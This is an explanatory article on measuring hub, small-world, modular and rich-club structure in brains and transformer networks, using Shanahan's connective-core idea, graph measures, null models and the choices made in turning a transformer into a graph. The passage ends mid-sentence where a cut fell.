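# Measuring hub, small-world and modular structure in artificial neural networks

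## What a connective core is, and what a transformer is made of

Neuroscientists often describe a brain as a graph, a set of nodes with links between them. The nodes are brain regions and the links are the bundles of nerve fibres between those regions. Graphs of very different brains share three features. Their regions form modules, which are groups with many connections inside the group and few to the rest. Most regions are only a few steps from most others. A small number of regions are hubs, with far more connections than average. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, uses the term "connective core" for a small set of densely interconnected hubs that collect information from all over a brain and send it out again.

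Artificial neural networks are graphs too, and researchers have begun to apply the same measures to them. The networks of most interest are transformers, the design behind today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Testing whether training gives a transformer anything like a connective core requires a definition of a core that works outside the brain and some idea of which parts of a transformer could form one.

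### From a theory of consciousness to a wiring diagram

Shanahan's idea grew out of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. Baars described the mind as many specialist processes working in parallel, on tasks such as recognising faces or parsing speech. The specialists compete, alone or in coalitions, for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. On this theory, a person is conscious of what passes through the workspace, and processing that stays inside the specialists is unconscious. Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, gives the example of a commuter who crosses Victoria Station in London on autopilot. He steers round a newspaper kiosk and apologises to a man he has bumped into, but a minute later he can report none of it, because direct links between sensory and motor processes controlled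 his actions. When he finds the Underground entrance shut, he has to stop and weigh his options, and afterwards he can describe the scene in detail.

Baars left open how a brain might carry this out. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues had proposed that long-range fibres do it in the human brain. Shanahan, in *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, recalls wanting an account that would also cover birds, whose brains have a very different layout. So he framed the theory more abstractly, in terms of the shape of the network rather than anatomy.

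Shanahan points out in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012) that one brain region can influence another directly only if a fibre joins them, so the wiring is good evidence of where information flows. On the internet, by contrast, packets can take any route, so the cables reveal little about who is communicating with whom. If any group of neurons might need to work with any other, directly connecting every pair among a thousand groups would take 499,500 links. Connecting each group to one common hub would take only a thousand, and a few interlinked hubs would do the same job with less crowding.

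A brain that broadcasts widely should therefore be a small-world network, a type of network that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz defined in 1998. In such a network, the paths between nodes are about as short as in a random graph, but a node's neighbours are much more likely to be connected to each other. The brain should also be modular, so that specialists can work without interference. It should have both provincial hubs, which serve a single module, and connector hubs, which carry traffic between modules. The connective core consists of the connector hubs and the links between them. Shanahan requires these hubs to be "topologically central to the whole network and richly connected to each other".

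Shanahan gives the core three jobs. It broadcasts, because activity there reaches most of the forebrain within a few steps. It also couples processes that have no direct link. His favourite example is Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, apparently combining what she knew about bending things and about tools. Finally, the core is where alliances of processes compete. Its capacity is limited, and in his account the winning alliance shuts the others out, so that an animal does one coherent thing at a time.

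Shanahan notes that a network can be modular and small-world without having a core, and he built a computer model of one in 2010. He also cautions that a core is "no guarantee of cognitive sophistication". Long fibres take up space and use energy, and he allows that brains may first have evolved hubs to save on wiring, with any cognitive benefit coming later.

### The evidence from human and pigeon brains

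The human evidence comes from brain scans that trace the paths of nerve fibres. In *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011) scanned 21 people and divided each brain into 82 regions. They found a rich club, a set of hubs with more links to one another than their number of connections alone would predict. It had twelve members, six in each hemisphere, including the thalamus, the hippocampus and the precuneus (a region near the midline at the back of the brain). Of the shortest paths between regions outside the club, 89% passed through at least one member, compared with 32% for randomly chosen sets of twelve regions.

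That comparison slightly overstates the club's importance, since many short paths run through hubs in almost any graph. A simulated lesion is a better test. When van den Heuvel and Sporns deleted the links among the twelve hubs from their graph, global efficiency, which is high when paths across the whole network are short, fell by 18%. Deleting links of the same total strength elsewhere reduced it by about 5% at most, even when those links ran from the same hubs to regions outside the club. The cortical members near the midline were connector hubs, which link modules, but the thalamus and putamen were provincial hubs, which do not.

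Where the brain's core lies depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. Earlier studies usually left out the cerebellum and treated a structure like the thalamus as one node, which inflates that node's number of connections. Schulte, Senden and colleagues (2025), in *The global communication pathways of the human brain*, used 718 regions, including 233 below the cortex and 125 in the cerebellum. They again found a rich club, but 60 of the 100 best-connected regions were subcortical and none was in the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. Removing the top 30 hubs (4% of all regions) in simulation halved the influence that modules had on one another. In neural networks too, a core need not be where most of the units are, and the choice of nodes can change where it appears to be.

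The pigeon was a test of Shanahan's theory, because he had predicted a core in birds before anyone had a wiring diagram of a bird's brain. Birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, and the tissue that forms a layered cortex in mammals forms clusters in birds. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) built a graph of 52 regions and 344 connections from four decades of studies that had traced individual pathways with dyes and other markers. The graph had five modules and five hubs, and all five hubs linked modules. One hub does much the same work as the prefrontal cortex in mammals, and another belongs to the hippocampal formation, as several human hubs do.

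The prediction held up, though less cleanly than that summary suggests. Only three of the five hubs formed a rich club; the other two had too few links to those three. The five modules came from adjusting the software's partition by hand, though the adjusted version also scored better. The small-world result depends on which random graphs are used for comparison. The pigeon's small-world index was 1.40 against random graphs in which every region keeps its own number of connections, where 1 means no more small-world than chance. It was 1.04 against random graphs with only the same total numbers of regions and connections, which Shanahan and colleagues call insignificant. Shanahan's 2010 definition uses this second comparison. Since a real brain with a recognised core passes some tests easily and others barely, a neural network should not be accepted or rejected on any single number.

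Finding a connective core in a system would not by itself show that the system is conscious. A core is a feature of how a system is organised, and inferring consciousness from it requires accepting global workspace theory, one of many competing theories. According to ScienceAlert, a 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and a broader count in 2024 found more than 200. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) directly tested Dehaene's version of workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system forms an integrated whole. The results challenged central assumptions of both, according to the press release, idw's *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025). Someone who doubts workspace theory can still ask whether a language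 model has a connective core.

### Five criteria for a core

To look for a core outside the brain, it helps to break the idea into tests that a network can fail one at a time:

1. Concentration: a few units hold an outsized share of the connections.
2. Mutual connection: those units connect densely to one another.
3. Reach across modules: they link different modules, and do not merely serve one.
4. Variable content sent to many readers: what they send out changes with the situation, and many other parts of the network respond to the changes.
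5. Selective damage when removed: taking them out harms the integration of information more than it harms routine processing.

Concentration, mutual connection and reach across modules restate Shanahan's definition of a core in measurable terms, though he never lists them as tests. Each study has to decide what counts as "outsized" or "densely" connected by comparing its network with random graphs.

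The demand for variable content adapts Shanahan's discussion, in the 2010 book, of when influence counts as information. Shanahan requires that a process can send a variety of signals to others, and that the receivers respond differently to different signals. The signals need not be identical for every receiver, and they need no built-in meaning. This rules out a unit that sends the same strong signal whatever the input. Such a unit might top every ranking of connections without broadcasting any information.

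The selective damage test is the furthest from anything Shanahan wrote. He says only that lesions to parts of the core would probably impair its function and are "not always catastrophic", since other routes usually remain. The test still follows from his theory. If habitual behaviour bypasses the workspace, losing the core should spare habits and hurt tasks that combine information from several sources. If the damage didn't have to be selective, the test would be far too easy to pass. A computer's power supply would pass it, because cutting the power stops everything the computer does, even though the power supply doesn't integrate information.

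The five criteria leave out a large part of Shanahan's account, in which alliances of processes compete to take over the core and each winner holds it briefly before giving way to another. A network could meet all five criteria without having this competition.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments because it is small, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, twelve in this case. A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It computes something from it and adds the result:

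x → x + (output of the attention heads) → that sum + (output of the MLP)

The running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, with 768 coordinates called channels. Every layer takes its input from the stream ("reading"), usually after a rescaling step, and adds its output back ("writing").

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores the current token and each earlier one, and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes a small vector from each of those positions, averages these vectors using the shares as weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For instance, a head that gives most of the total share to the previous mention of a name can copy information about that name to the current position. The small GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

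The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the small GPT-2. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the channels and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The result determines how much of that neuron's fixed vector is added to the stream. Some newer models have several parallel MLPs in each layer, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

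Training sets a transformer's weights, such as the multipliers in a neuron's weighted sum, and they stay fixed afterwards. The model computes its activations, such as a neuron's output or the contents of the stream, afresh for each input. Roughly, weights correspond to a brain's anatomy and activations to its activity. Attention fits this analogy less well, because the shares that a head assigns look like connections between tokens but are activations, which change with every sentence.

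Information also flows in only one direction through the layers during a single run, whereas brain regions send signals back and forth. A head in layer 8 can affect layers 9 to 12 but not layers 1 to 7. Its results can reach the early layers only through the token the model produces, which becomes part of the next input.

The residual stream as a whole shouldn't count as a connective core, even though it resembles a workspace in that every component writes to it and every later component can read from it. A transformer with random weights has the same stream, and a medium that carries all the traffic doesn't single out a small set of hubs. Shanahan could also treat the absence of a fibre in the brain as evidence, but in a transformer a path exists from each component to everything in the layers above it. A core produced by training would therefore have to show up in the strength of the connections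 or in the activity that passes along them, concentrated in a few heads, neurons, channels or experts.

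## The graph measures and the random networks they are compared with

Network science has standard measures for three of the five criteria (concentration, mutual connection and reach across modules) and ways to simulate damage. None of these measures means much alone, because random graphs also have short paths, links between hubs and even some modular structure. The choice of random graph for comparison can change the result, as it did for the pigeon's small-world index.

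A small network of twelve nodes in three groups of four shows how the measures work. Every node links to every other node in its group, which makes 18 links. One node in each group, its hub, also links to the hubs of the other two groups. That adds three links, for a total of 21 out of a possible 66.

### Links, neighbours and paths

A node's degree, k, is its number of links. The nine ordinary nodes have degree 3 and the three hubs have degree 5, so the average is 3.5. In many graphs the links have weights, such as the number of fibres in a bundle, and a node's strength is the sum of the weights on its links:

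s = Σ w

In the example every link has weight 1, so strength equals degree.

The clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among a node's neighbours that really exist. If a node has k neighbours with e links among them, then

C = 2e / k(k − 1)

An ordinary node's three neighbours all link to one another, so its clustering is 1. A hub has five neighbours, which form ten pairs. Only four of those pairs are linked, three within the hub's own group and one between the other two hubs. The hub's clustering is therefore 0.4, and the average over all twelve nodes is 0.85.

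The distance d between two nodes is the smallest number of links on any route between them. Average path length, L, is the mean of d over all pairs. In the example, 21 pairs are at distance 1, 18 pairs (a hub and an ordinary node from another group) are at distance 2, and 27 pairs (ordinary nodes from different groups) are at distance 3, so L = 138/66, or about 2.09.

Global efficiency is the mean of 1/d instead:

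E = average of 1/d over all pairs

Here E is 39/66, or 0.59. Efficiency remains usable when some nodes have no route between them. The distance d between two such nodes is infinite, which makes the average path length infinite too, but 1/d is zero.

Removing the three hubs splits the example network into three disconnected triangles, and efficiency among the nine remaining nodes drops from 0.50 to 0.25. If one ordinary node is removed from each group instead, no path between the remaining nodes gets longer.

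This is still not a fair test of whether the hubs are special, because they also have more links than the nodes they are compared with. A better test would remove other nodes with similar connections, but the example has none. *Exploring the Role of the Rich Club in Network Control* describes such a comparison for human brain networks, with reference regions chosen to resemble the rich club in their connections.

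### The small-world ratio

Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, turned the definition of a small-world network into a single number:

S = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

By their definition, a network is small-world if S is greater than 1. The simplest comparison is a random graph, which has the same numbers of nodes and links but places the links at random. With 21 of 66 possible links present, two neighbours of a node have a 0.32 chance of being linked, so C_random is about 0.32. A common approximation for the random graph's path length is the logarithm of the number of nodes divided by the logarithm of the average degree, which gives 1.98. The example network has 2.7 times the clustering of the random graph and paths only 5% longer, so S is about 2.5.

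The twelve-node graph's S is higher than the 2.04 that *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* reports for a human brain network of 54 regions, but this does not mean that the graph is more of a small world than the brain. Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016), in *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, warn that the usual small-world measures depend on density, the share of possible links that a graph contains. Values of S are therefore hard to compare between graphs of different densities.

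Another problem with the human figure is that its network links two brain regions when their cortical thickness correlates across 124 people, not when fibres are known to connect them. If A correlates strongly with B and B with C, then A tends to correlate with C as well, which closes a triangle and raises the clustering. Hosseini and Kesler (2013), in *Influence of Choice of Null Network on Small-World Parameters*, therefore argue that networks with randomly placed links are a poor comparison for such graphs. One alternative they tested is to randomise the underlying data and recompute the correlations. The same caution applies to any graph that links a language model's units when their activity correlates.

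### Modules, connectors and clubs

Modularity, Q, measures how many more links fall inside modules than chance would put there. For a graph with m links,

Q = sum over modules of [ l/m − (d/2m)² ]

where l is the number of links inside a module and d is the total degree of its nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the module. The second is the share to expect if every node kept its degree but the links joined nodes at random. Each group in the example contains 6 of the 21 links (0.286) and a third of all link ends, so chance would give it a ninth of the links (0.111). The difference, summed over three groups, is 0.52. Putting all twelve nodes into one module gives a Q of exactly zero, and no division into three modules can score above 0.67.

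Once a graph has modules, the participation coefficient measures how evenly a node spreads its links across them:

P = 1 − sum over modules of (links to that module / k)²

An ordinary node has all its links in one module, so P is 0. A hub has three links in its own module and one in each of the other two, so P = 1 − (9 + 1 + 1)/25, or 0.56. P distinguishes connector hubs from provincial hubs.

The rich-club coefficient measures how densely the best-connected nodes link to one another. Take the N nodes with degree above some threshold k, and count the E links among them:

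φ(k) = 2E / N(N − 1)

With a threshold of 3, the example's rich nodes are its three hubs. All three possible links among them exist, so φ is 1, the highest possible value.

### What a random graph should keep

A raw value of 1 looks decisive, but nodes with many links are likely to link to each other anyway. Colizza, Flammini and colleagues, in *Detecting rich-club ordering in complex networks*, showed that φ rises with the threshold even in a completely random graph. They proposed dividing it by the value in random graphs where every node keeps its own degree:

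φ_norm(k) = φ(k) / φ_random(k)

A result above 1 indicates a rich club. To make such a random graph, a program picks two links, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their ends to give A–D and C–B. It skips any swap that would create a duplicate link or join a node to itself. After many swaps the pattern of links is random, but every node has as many links as before.

In the example, any two nodes in a plain random graph share a link with probability 0.32, so the hubs are 3.1 times as densely linked as chance predicts. If the hubs keep their five links each, the chance that two of them share a link is 25/42, or about 0.6, by Colizza and colleagues' approximation, and the normalised value falls to 1.7. Even that is weak evidence in such a small graph, since roughly one rewired graph in four or five would contain the same fully linked trio by chance. Researchers therefore generate hundreds or thousands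 of random graphs and count how many match the real one.

A rich club can also disappear after normalising. Earlier work had described one among the internet's provider-run networks. Colizza and colleagues found that the hubs there, and those in a network of yeast proteins, had fewer links to one another than in rewired versions of the same networks. A co-authorship network of physicists did have a rich club by this test.

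Mondragón and Zhou (2008), in *Ensembles of reference networks based on the rich-club structure for non-evolving networks*, objected to how people were reading these results. The seven best-connected nodes of the internet all link to one another, although the normalised value is below 1. The twenty best-connected physicists have few links among themselves, although the normalised value is above 1. The raw coefficient measures how dense the club is, and the normalised one compares that density with the density expected in random networks. A connective core has to be dense, so a high normalised value isn't enough to identify one, and a low value doesn't prove that the hubs are poorly linked. *Generalized Rich-Club Ordering in Networks* (2018) notes that when hubs have very high degrees, rewiring may barely change the links among them, so the random graphs contain nearly the same club as the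 real network.

The normalised value also does not show how a rich club arose. Mondragón and Zhou grew two networks to 10,000 nodes by the same rule, in which new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones. The network that started from ten fully linked nodes ended up with a fully linked rich club, but the one that started from a ring of ten nodes did not. In networks that grow or learn, a rich club can be left over from the initial structure.

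Choosing a random graph is harder still when links have weights, because ordinary rewiring preserves the number of links at each node but not their total weight, called the node's strength. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* (Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary rewiring with two methods that try to preserve both. One assigns the original weights by rank. The other, simulated annealing, swaps weights between links until each node's strength is close to its original value. In brain networks from 70 people scanned in Lausanne, only the comparison with simulated annealing showed a significant weighted rich club. The comparison with the rank method did not show one in a second set of scans either.

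This result seems odd, since a random graph that keeps more of the real network's features usually differs less from it. Milisav and colleagues suggest that many of the links between brain hubs are long and weak, so the hubs have less strength than their degree implies. Ordinary rewiring gives them too much strength, which makes the threshold for detecting a rich club too high.

The placement of weights can also be mistaken for an effect of the wiring. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) tests artificial networks whose internal connections come from brain scans, and measures how their errors differ from those of randomised versions. Moving the weights around while leaving the wiring unchanged accounted for 40% of the apparent effect of adult brain wiring with simple shuffling, 77% with another null model and 79% with the rank method. Anyone who compares a trained network with a randomised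 one needs to know whether the randomisation changed the wiring or the weights.

Physical space also constrains brain networks. In *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014) randomly rewired a map of 998 cortical regions without letting any region's total wiring get longer. The resulting networks kept most of the real cortex's rich-club structure but were clearly less modular. Short wiring and the number of links at each region may therefore explain much of the human rich club, but the strong modularity needs further explanation.

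A null model preserves some properties of a network, and comparing the two can reveal only structure that those properties don't explain. Plain random graphs preserve almost none of a network's properties, so nearly every real network looks unusual beside them. A null model that preserves too much can reproduce the structure under study. For a transformer, the null model would also need to preserve the layers, which rule out many links.

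### Modules in random graphs

Q has a null model built into its formula, but a network's Q still needs to be compared with that of random networks because algorithms search an enormous number of divisions of the nodes for the one with the highest Q. A search that large will find groups that have extra internal links by chance.

In *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral analyzed a random graph of 200 nodes in which each pair had a 2% chance of a link. If the nodes are divided at random into seven groups, each group contains about 8 internal links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 internal links per group. Their formula gives that division a Q of about 0.49, nearly as high as the 0.52 of the example with real modules. This is also above the range of 0.3 to 0.4 that researchers often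 take as a clear sign of modules.

The fair comparison for a graph's Q is the highest Q that the same algorithm can find in random graphs. For a random graph with the size and density of the twelve-node example, Guimerà and colleagues' approximation gives about 0.27, so the example's Q is high by comparison. Comparing it with random divisions of the same graph would be a mistake. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) point out in *Modularity and random graphs* that such divisions score below zero on average, so almost any division an algorithm finds will look impressive beside them.

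The highest Q that a random graph can reach by chance depends on its density. Guimerà and colleagues estimated that this maximum falls with the average degree raised to the power of two-thirds, but mathematicians have since proved that it falls more slowly, with the square root of the average degree. McDiarmid and Skerman quote a 2025 result that, in large random graphs, Q almost always stays below 3.06 divided by that square root. This limit is about 0.31 for an average degree of 100 and about 0.03 for an average degree of 10,000. A Q of 0.1 could therefore be strong evidence of modules in a very dense graph, while a Q of 0.4 could arise by chance in a sparse one.

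Maximising Q can also miss obvious modules. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy considered fully connected groups joined in a ring by single links, like the three groups in the twelve-node example. As the ring grows, each group becomes a smaller part of the whole, and chance predicts fewer links between any two of them. Eventually chance predicts less than one link between neighbouring groups, so merging them raises Q even though the groups themselves have not changed. For groups of four nodes, this happens once the ring has more than 14 groups. With 16 groups, the correct division scores 0.795 and the division into merged pairs scores 0.804.

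In general, two modules joined by one link, each with one other link to the rest of the graph, merge if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links, where m is the number of links in the whole graph. In a graph with a million links that threshold is around 700, so quite large modules can go undetected. Modules with more links to each other or to the rest of the graph can merge at even larger sizes.

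The usual remedy is a resolution parameter that multiplies the chance term in Q, so that higher values favour smaller modules. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) tests this on a ring of 50 groups of five nodes. The standard method found the right groups only when the parameter was between 5 and 40. At lower values, including the default of 1, it returned far fewer than 50 groups. A version that allowed only modules of two to eight nodes found all 50 at the default setting. Both remedies work best when researchers already know roughly how large the modules are, which they seldom do for a trained neural network.

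The best division can also be fragile. McDiarmid and Skerman show that deleting one link changes the maximum Q by less than 2/m but can split a module in two. Any participation coefficient calculated from those modules will then change too. A claim that certain nodes connect a network's modules should therefore hold across several module-finding methods and resolutions.

### Rich club or diverse club

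In the twelve-node example, the nodes with the most links also have the highest participation, but this is often not true in real networks. Suppose a thirteenth node joins the example, with one link to an ordinary node in each group. Its degree would be 3, lower than any hub's, but its participation would be 0.67, higher than any hub's. A node with a hundred links, all inside one module, would have a participation of 0.

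Bertolero, Yeo and D'Esposito (2017), in *The diverse club*, asked which kind of node does more to hold a network together. They analysed the wiring and activity of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the wiring of the macaque cortex, human brain activity, the US power grid and the world's air routes. In each network they called the top 20% of nodes by strength the rich club and the top 20% by participation the diverse club. In the human data, each club had 53 of 264 regions, and the clubs overlapped by at most 23%.

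Compared with rewired graphs, members of the diverse club were usually at least as densely linked to one another as members of the rich club. Bertolero and colleagues then deleted between 50% and 90% of the links within one of the clubs. In every network, paths became longer when the deleted links were in the diverse club. Brain regions in the diverse club were more active in tasks that engaged more modules (an average correlation of 0.45), whereas those in the rich club were less active (−0.37).

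Bertolero and colleagues also simulated evolution with a program that started from 100 randomly linked nodes and repeatedly moved links to raise both modularity and efficiency. The resulting networks had a densely linked diverse club but no rich club. The researchers conclude that the diverse club is the real integrative core and that the rich club may instead keep slow background activity stable.

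The case against the rich club is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Some of the groups that Bertolero and colleagues call rich clubs were no more densely linked than expected by chance, so they were not rich clubs in the usual sense. The human data consisted of correlations in activity, which they note can artificially inflate a node's strength. In the networks made of physical connections, the two clubs overlapped more, by 18% to 63%. Van den Heuvel and Sporns found the human rich club in a map of fibres, which Bertolero and colleagues did not test.

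Other evidence on the rich club is mixed. In *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) simulated activity on the wiring of four species and measured its complexity, which is low when all regions act independently or all act in unison, and high when the correlations between regions vary widely. Cutting every link inside the rich club lowered complexity by 4.8% in the macaque, 2.6% in the cat and 2.3% in *C. elegans*, significantly more than cutting the same number of other links at random. In humans it lowered complexity by only 1.5%, and 22% of the random cuts lowered it more. How serious this kind of damage looks can therefore depend on whether it is measured by the variety of activity or by path length, where the effect can be larger.

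Participation fits Shanahan's definition better than degree does, since his core consists of hubs that connect modules. But participation can't replace degree, because a node with only three links, like the thirteenth, isn't a hub however varied those links are. A candidate core should have a large share of the links or their strength, high participation under more than one division into modules, and more links among its members than a suitable null model predicts. None of these measures can test for variable content, because a graph records which nodes are linked and how strongly, but not what passes between them.

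## Turning a trained transformer into a graph

Graph measures such as degree, clustering and modularity require a list of nodes and links, which a transformer doesn't come with. Researchers have to decide what counts as a node or a link, whether links have a direction and a sign, and which links are too weak to keep. Each decision can change which components look like hubs. Some features of the graph follow from the transformer's design, regardless of what it has learned, and others depend on details of the weights that don't affect what the model computes.

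### Choosing the nodes

Researchers commonly treat each attention head and each MLP as a node. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) does this for the small GPT-2, which gives 156 nodes, made up of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one per layer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which examines the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, also uses heads and MLPs, but usually counts each one as a separate node at each token position. Counted that way, the small GPT-2 would have 15,600 nodes on a text of 100 tokens.

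An MLP is a very coarse node, since it can contain thousands of neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) instead has a separate node for every neuron, every attention head, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. This produces about 630 million pairs of nodes to score in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

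Other researchers use larger or more abstract nodes. Nicolini (2026), in *Connections to network neuroscience*, a blog post that proposes experiments but reports no measurements, suggests whole layers, among other options. A layer graph is small and easy to read, but it can't show whether a single head is highly connected. Nodes can also be channels of the residual stream, or learned features, which are directions that a second network finds in the model's activations. They can also be tokens, linked by attention shares. A token graph describes how a model handles one particular text, so its hubs are tokens in that text rather than parts of the model.

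### Choosing the links

The most direct way to link two neurons is by the weight between them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) linked neurons in adjacent layers of image-recognition networks, using the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the link. Each layer in these networks feeds only the next.

Two attention heads have no single weight between them. One head writes to the residual stream through one matrix, W, and a later head reads from the stream through another, R. Wang's coupling coefficient measures how well the two match:

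C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from. It is 1 if the directions are the same or opposite and 0 if they are at right angles. For heads, C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines. Each pair of heads gets three scores because the later head uses what it reads to compute queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine how much the head attends to each token, and values determine what it copies.

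Links based on weights require no text, but they show only what could pass between two components. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) based links on activity instead. They ran models on 400 reasoning questions and linked heads whose queries (the vectors that set what a head looks for) varied together from question to question. But two heads may vary together because both depend on the same earlier component, with nothing passing between them. Ablation can separate these cases by switching off one component and measuring how much another changes, though the result holds only for the texts tested.

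Weights and ablations give each link a direction, from an earlier component to a later one, while correlations do not. If we ignore direction, as Filan and colleagues do, a head that sends to many others and a head that receives from many others can both have a high degree, but Shanahan's connective core has to both send and receive widely. Ignoring signs also loses information. If a neuron receives the same signal through weights of +2 and −2, the two cancel out, but a graph of absolute values gives the neuron a strength of 4. Researchers often drop signs anyway, because most standard measures assume positive weights.

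The definition of a link can change the graph's shape even when the nodes stay the same. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of heads in two ways, one for interactions that combine and transform information and one for interactions that preserve it. The first score gives a graph with more connections across the whole model, and the second gives one with more local clusters.

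### Cutting off weak links

Most ways of scoring links give nearly every pair of nodes some value above zero. To get a graph with gaps in it, researchers delete the links below a cut-off. Suppose six heads, A to F, have these similarities:

- 0.9 between any two of A, B and C
- 0.7 between any two of D, E and F
- 0.5 between C and D
- 0.3 between F and each of A, B and C
- 0.1 for the five remaining pairs

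The table shows the graph at five cut-offs, counting the clustering of a node without links as zero.

| Keep links of at least | Links | Average clustering | Global efficiency | Best-connected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | A, B and C |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | none stands out |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.69 | C and D |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.83 | F |
| 0 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none stands out |

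At a threshold of 0.4, C and D are connector hubs between two groups. At 0.2, F is linked to every other head. If all the links are kept with their weights, C is the strongest node, with a total link weight of 2.7 compared with 2.3 for F.

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem with graphs of brain activity. In *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters*, Adamovich, Zakharov and colleagues (2022) tried different cut-offs on 146 recordings of resting brains, using five measures of synchrony. The global graph measures changed so much that a study's conclusions could depend on the cut-off. According to *Functional brain networks* (2014), triangles can't appear in very sparse graphs, and adding a few weak links can make a network small-world.

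*Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) lists three common ways to set a cut-off: fix the minimum strength, fix the average degree, or fix the density, which is the share of pairs that keep a link. A fixed minimum strength gives more links to a network whose similarities are higher overall, and extra links shorten paths. A fixed density removes that difference but may keep noisy links in a weakly connected network. *Graph analysis of functional brain networks* (2014) therefore describes comparing networks across a range of densities.

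Huang and colleagues kept the strongest 25% of pairs. They chose this figure after trying several densities because it allowed consistent comparisons between families of models. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it makes it more important to see the results at the other densities. In the six-head example, the same rule would keep only the triangle of A, B and C.

A statistical test can also set the cut-off. If a reader and a writer had random orientations in the stream, C² would average 1/d, where d is the number of channels, or 1/768 in the small GPT-2. Wang compared each pair's score with this average and found that 47% of the scores between heads were at least two standard deviations above it, so this test would keep nearly half of all possible links. To find links that stand out even among pairs that training has aligned, Wang instead compared each score with the typical score for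 pairs of the same kind the same number of layers apart. Allowing at most 5% false discoveries left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links.

### What the architecture fixes before training

In a network where each layer feeds only the next, no three neurons can form a triangle, because at least two of them will be in the same layer or two or more layers apart, and so have no link. Clustering is therefore zero, and so is the small-world index, whatever the network has learned. A random graph of the same density contains triangles, so comparing the two would show only that the network has layers. Ordinary rewiring has the same problem, because swapping the ends of two links can join neurons that are in the same layer or several layers apart.

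*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* links each attention head in a transformer to every later node, because the residual stream connects them. For the small GPT-2, this gives a graph with 156 nodes and 12,090 pairs of nodes. Every pair is linked except the 792 pairs of heads that share a layer, which run in parallel. The density is 93%, the average clustering is also about 0.93 and the average path length is 1.07. The same model with random weights has exactly the same values. *Cluster-Span Threshold* (2016) points out that clustering and path length both equal 1 in a complete graph, and this graph is nearly complete.

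The order of the layers also creates apparent hubs. A head in the first layer of the small GPT-2 can send output to 144 later components, while a head in the last layer can send it only to the MLP that follows. Counting outgoing links will therefore make early components look like hubs, and counting incoming links will do the same for late ones. Neighbouring layers can also have very similar contents even if they do unrelated work, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

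A useful graph of a transformer therefore needs weighted links and a null model that respects the layers. Filan and colleagues built such a null model by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer and measuring the resulting network, repeating this 50 times. Some of their networks had lost 90% of their weights to pruning, which deletes weights that matter little. For these, they also shuffled only the remaining weights among their existing positions, which preserves the wiring. In the examples they plotted, the trained networks were the most modular, followed by the shuffled networks that kept the wiring, then those that did not. Some of the modularity therefore came from which weights survived pruning, and some from their values.

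Shuffling a layer also scatters each neuron's large weights, so neurons end up with more similar strengths. This makes shuffling suitable for testing whether strength is unusually concentrated, but less suitable for finding a rich club, which calls for a null model that preserves each node's strength. Wang's random orientations are better for this because they preserve the internal strengths of both components and randomise only how well the two align. Untrained models fit this null model closely, with only 2–3% of head pairs more than two standard deviations above chance and a similar share below. In the trained small GPT-2, on the score that concerns which tokens match, 55% of pairs are that far above chance and 34% are that far below, so training has pushed many heads out of alignment as well as bringing others into it.

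### Different weights, same function

Even a weighted graph with a good null model can mislead, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If someone multiplies such a neuron's incoming weights by ten, its output becomes ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, in which α can be any positive number:

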